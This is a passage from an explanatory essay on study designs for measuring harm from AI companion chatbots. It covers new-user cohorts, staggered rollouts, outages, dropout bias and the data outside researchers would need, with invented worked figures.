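Randomised studies avoid most of these difficulties. The month-long chatbot trials and the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues asked people to give up AI for two weeks can both support causal claims. But nobody will randomise a million people for a year, so researchers need other ways to make fair comparisons. Drug researchers and economists have developed several that would suit chatbots, each relying on a different assumption.

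#### New users with an active comparator

Many surveys recruit people who already use a product. *Living with AI Companions* required at least a month on Character.AI, and about half of its participants had used the app for more than a year. Suppose 1,000 people download a companion app, and 100 become distressed within weeks and delete it. A survey of users six months later can't include those 100, so the app looks safer than it is. A new-user cohort avoids this by following everyone from their first day.

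Investigators also need a comparison group. They can use an active comparator, which is another product that people choose for a similar reason. Companion app users, for example, might be compared with people who joined an online support group in the same month, since both groups were looking for company. People who never look for company online are a poor choice because they are probably less lonely to begin with.

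The design assumes that, once investigators have adjusted for age, loneliness, depression and similar factors, people's choice between the two products is unrelated to how their lives would have gone anyway. That may well be false. Someone may choose the chatbot out of fear of other people, and would have become more isolated even without the chatbot. Results also depend on what the product is compared with. If support groups relieve loneliness, a companion app that has no effect on it will look harmful by comparison.

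#### Emulating a target trial

Investigators can also write the protocol for the trial they would have liked to run and imitate it with existing records. Suppose they want to know whether a voluntary daily time limit prevents dependence. In the ideal trial, they would randomly assign users in their second month to turn on a limit or carry on without one, then follow both groups for twelve weeks. To imitate this, they would take all the users who were eligible in a given week and compare those who turned on a limit that week with those who didn't, following both groups from the same day. They could repeat this for each week.

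Starting follow-up on the same day for both groups prevents a bias that would make limits look protective even if they did nothing. The bias would arise if investigators compared everyone who ever set a limit with everyone who never did, and counted from the first download. A man who set a limit in week ten would then add ten weeks without trouble to the limit group, but if he had run into trouble and deleted the app in week four, he would have counted as a person without a limit.

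The key assumption, that the records contain whatever led people to set a limit, will usually be false. Many people set a limit because they have noticed a problem or because someone at home has complained, so limits could appear to cause the dependence they were meant to prevent. Investigators could reduce this bias by asking every user about loss of control each month, before anyone sets a limit.

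#### Comparing people with themselves

A within-person study compares someone's weeks of heavy chatbot use with the same person's weeks of lighter use. Tom, the invented user who opens his app when anxious, might sleep six hours a night in heavy weeks and seven in light ones. His personality, upbringing and income are the same in both, so they can't explain the difference.

The design assumes that nothing else changes along with chatbot use, but Tom's workload might. A deadline could both keep him awake and lead him to use the app. Diaries that record work, quarrels and illness would help account for such changes.

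The design is also poorly suited to measuring harm that develops slowly. If six months of heavy use have gradually damaged Tom's sleep, he will sleep badly in light weeks too, and the difference between his heavy and light weeks will underestimate the damage. The design works best for short-term effects, such as a bad night after a late conversation.

#### Staggered rollouts

Companies often release a feature in one country before another, so researchers can compare groups that users did not choose to be in. Suppose a companion app starts sending daily messages asking how the user is, in Canada in March and in Australia in June. Researchers regularly survey people who joined before the feature existed, and count those who have recently both failed to cut down and lost sleep, human contact or work time.

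| Invented share of users harmed | November | February | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (messages from March) | 2.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Australia (messages from June) | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.9% |

The share also rose in Australia, where nobody had received the messages. As in the proposed study of a model's retirement, a difference-in-differences analysis subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (4.6 − 3.0) − (2.9 − 2.4) = 1.1 percentage points

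Among a million Canadian users, that would be 11,000 extra people. If the investigators surveyed 5,000 different users in each country each time, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 2.1 points, so the true number could plausibly be from 1,000 to 21,000.

The method assumes that, without the messages, the two countries would have changed by the same amount. Both countries' figures rose by 0.4 points between November and February, which supports this assumption. If Canada had started at 2.0% in November, its figure would have risen 0.6 points more than Australia's before the messages began. That trend, continuing, could have explained more than half of the apparent effect.

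Trends that were parallel in the past may not stay parallel. Canada moves from winter to spring between February and May, while Australia moves from summer to autumn. If people feel less lonely in spring, the analysis would underestimate the harm. Two countries in the same hemisphere would make a better pair.

Slow-onset harm causes a further problem once Australia gets the messages too. Suppose the share of users harmed then rises by 1.6 points in Australia by August, and the messages again cause 1.1 of those points. In Canada, the share rises by the usual 0.5 points plus another 0.4, because the harm there is still growing. If investigators used Canada as the comparison, they would calculate an effect of 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7 points, underestimating the harm because it grows with time. They should compare Australia with a country that still doesn't have the feature.

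A company could remove most of these doubts by randomly choosing which users get a feature first. That would make the rollout an experiment, and Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and consent to experiments on their emotional wellbeing. The company could invite users to join a study of new features and randomise the order of access only among those who accept.

#### Outages

Because their timing doesn't depend on how a user feels, outages can reveal a chatbot's effect on sleep as well as how much people want access. Suppose a companion app goes down from ten at night until two in the morning. Users who let their phones record their sleep get three minutes more than usual that night, compared with users of another app that kept working. Most of them would have been asleep or busy anyway. If only 10% would have opened the app during those hours, and the outage affected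 nobody else, the effect on that 10% is

3 minutes / 0.10 = 30 minutes

The calculation assumes that the outage affected sleep only by stopping conversations. Some people may have lain awake trying to reconnect, which would hide part of the benefit. Others may have switched to the other app and slept badly as a result, which would distort the comparison. Outages may also happen when demand is unusually high, such as on the night of an election, when people sleep badly for other reasons.

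Outages are useful for studying craving and lost sleep, but even a clean result would describe only a single night, so it couldn't show how a year of use affects a friendship.

Of these designs, staggered rollouts seem the most promising for studying harm that develops slowly, because the company chooses the date and the comparison can last for months. A result would be more credible if it appeared in both a rollout and a new-user cohort, because seasonal differences between two countries are unlikely to produce the same error as differences in shyness between two groups of users.

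### Dropout and the use of several chatbots

All of these designs can fail if people drop out. About 95% of the people who dropped out of *Living with AI Companions* had left the website through which the researchers recruited them, but the dropouts still differed from the people who returned. The odds of returning fell by about 37% for each standard deviation of more intensive use at the start, and by about 27% for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing.

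Heavy users who were doing well were therefore especially likely to be missing, which would make heavy use look somewhat worse. But some heavy users may have left because the app had taken over their lives, and losing them would make heavy use look better. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. It relied partly on how many tasks a person had previously completed on the recruitment website. The correction works if this number affects wellbeing only through factors the researchers measured. That isn't certain, because a person who spends all day on paid surveys may be short of money or company.

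In the study by Suh and colleagues, 76.5% of participants returned for follow-up. But 74% of those who didn't return had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. Investigators can sometimes reduce such losses by offering a two-minute questionnaire to people who refuse the full one, and by asking participants at the start for a second way to contact them.

Switching between chatbots can look like recovery in one company's records. If Tom moves eight of his twelve daily visits to another app, the first company will see his use fall by two-thirds. This is a growing problem for studies that rely on a single company's data, since ChatGPT's market share had fallen below half by June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Use of several chatbots also weakens comparisons between users and non-users, because some supposed non-users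 are talking to a different product.

Surveys can ask about every product at once. Suh and colleagues asked about 13, including companion apps, but scored each person only by the highest frequency they reported for any one product. Someone who talked to three chatbots every day therefore got the same score as someone who talked to one every day. Adding up visits across products would be better, and phones already record the time people spend in each app.

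### The data outside researchers would need

Almost all usage records belong to AI companies, and outside researchers have so far received only summaries. Researchers can download usage data from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* through a programme called OpenAI Signals. Anthropic went further in a pilot that began in February 2026, described in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The pilot let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, write their own questions about Claude conversations. Claude answered the questions for about 250,000 conversations per group, and the researchers received totals and short descriptions. They were free to publish unflattering results.

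This method would suit a study of what people discuss with Claude, but not of dependence. The researchers never saw individual records, and each group's data came from a separate sample, so nobody could follow a user from one month to the next. Researchers would also have to word their questions carefully. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where there is nothing notable. If asked "How does this user depend on Claude?", for example, Claude would report dependence in every conversation.

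To study dependence, researchers need to link several kinds of data about the same people, with their consent.

| Data | Who has it | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and length of each visit, model version, memory and notification settings | Chatbot companies | To measure exposure |
| Time spent in every chatbot app | The user's phone | To detect switching |
| Loneliness, mood, sleep and human contact, from before first use if possible | The research team | To separate earlier problems from later ones |
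| Failed attempts to cut down, asked every month | The research team | To measure loss of control |
| Dates of rollouts, updates and outages in each region | Chatbot companies | To find natural experiments |
| Reasons for leaving the study or the app | The research team | To judge bias from dropout |

Researchers might not need to read any conversations. Phang and colleagues linked survey answers to accounts inside OpenAI and kept only the classifiers' labels, not the text. An independent body could do the same for several companies. Each participant would get a random code, the companies would send usage records under that code, and only the independent body would know whose code it was.

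Asking for consent introduces bias, because people who are ashamed of using a companion app may refuse. Researchers should invite a random sample of users instead of advertising for volunteers. Companies could then publish usage totals for everyone invited and for those who agreed to take part. If 12% of everyone invited were active after midnight but only 5% of those who agreed were, the study probably missed many late-night users.

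Privacy is a serious obstacle to such studies, but not a reason to rule them out. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's summaries, and they failed. Individual records covering a year would be much riskier, since the exact times of someone's visits could form a unique pattern. Anthropic says it would reconsider its privacy assessment if it supported research that follows people over time. Researchers could analyse such records on a secure system that releases only checked results, and participants could be allowed to withdraw and have their data deleted.
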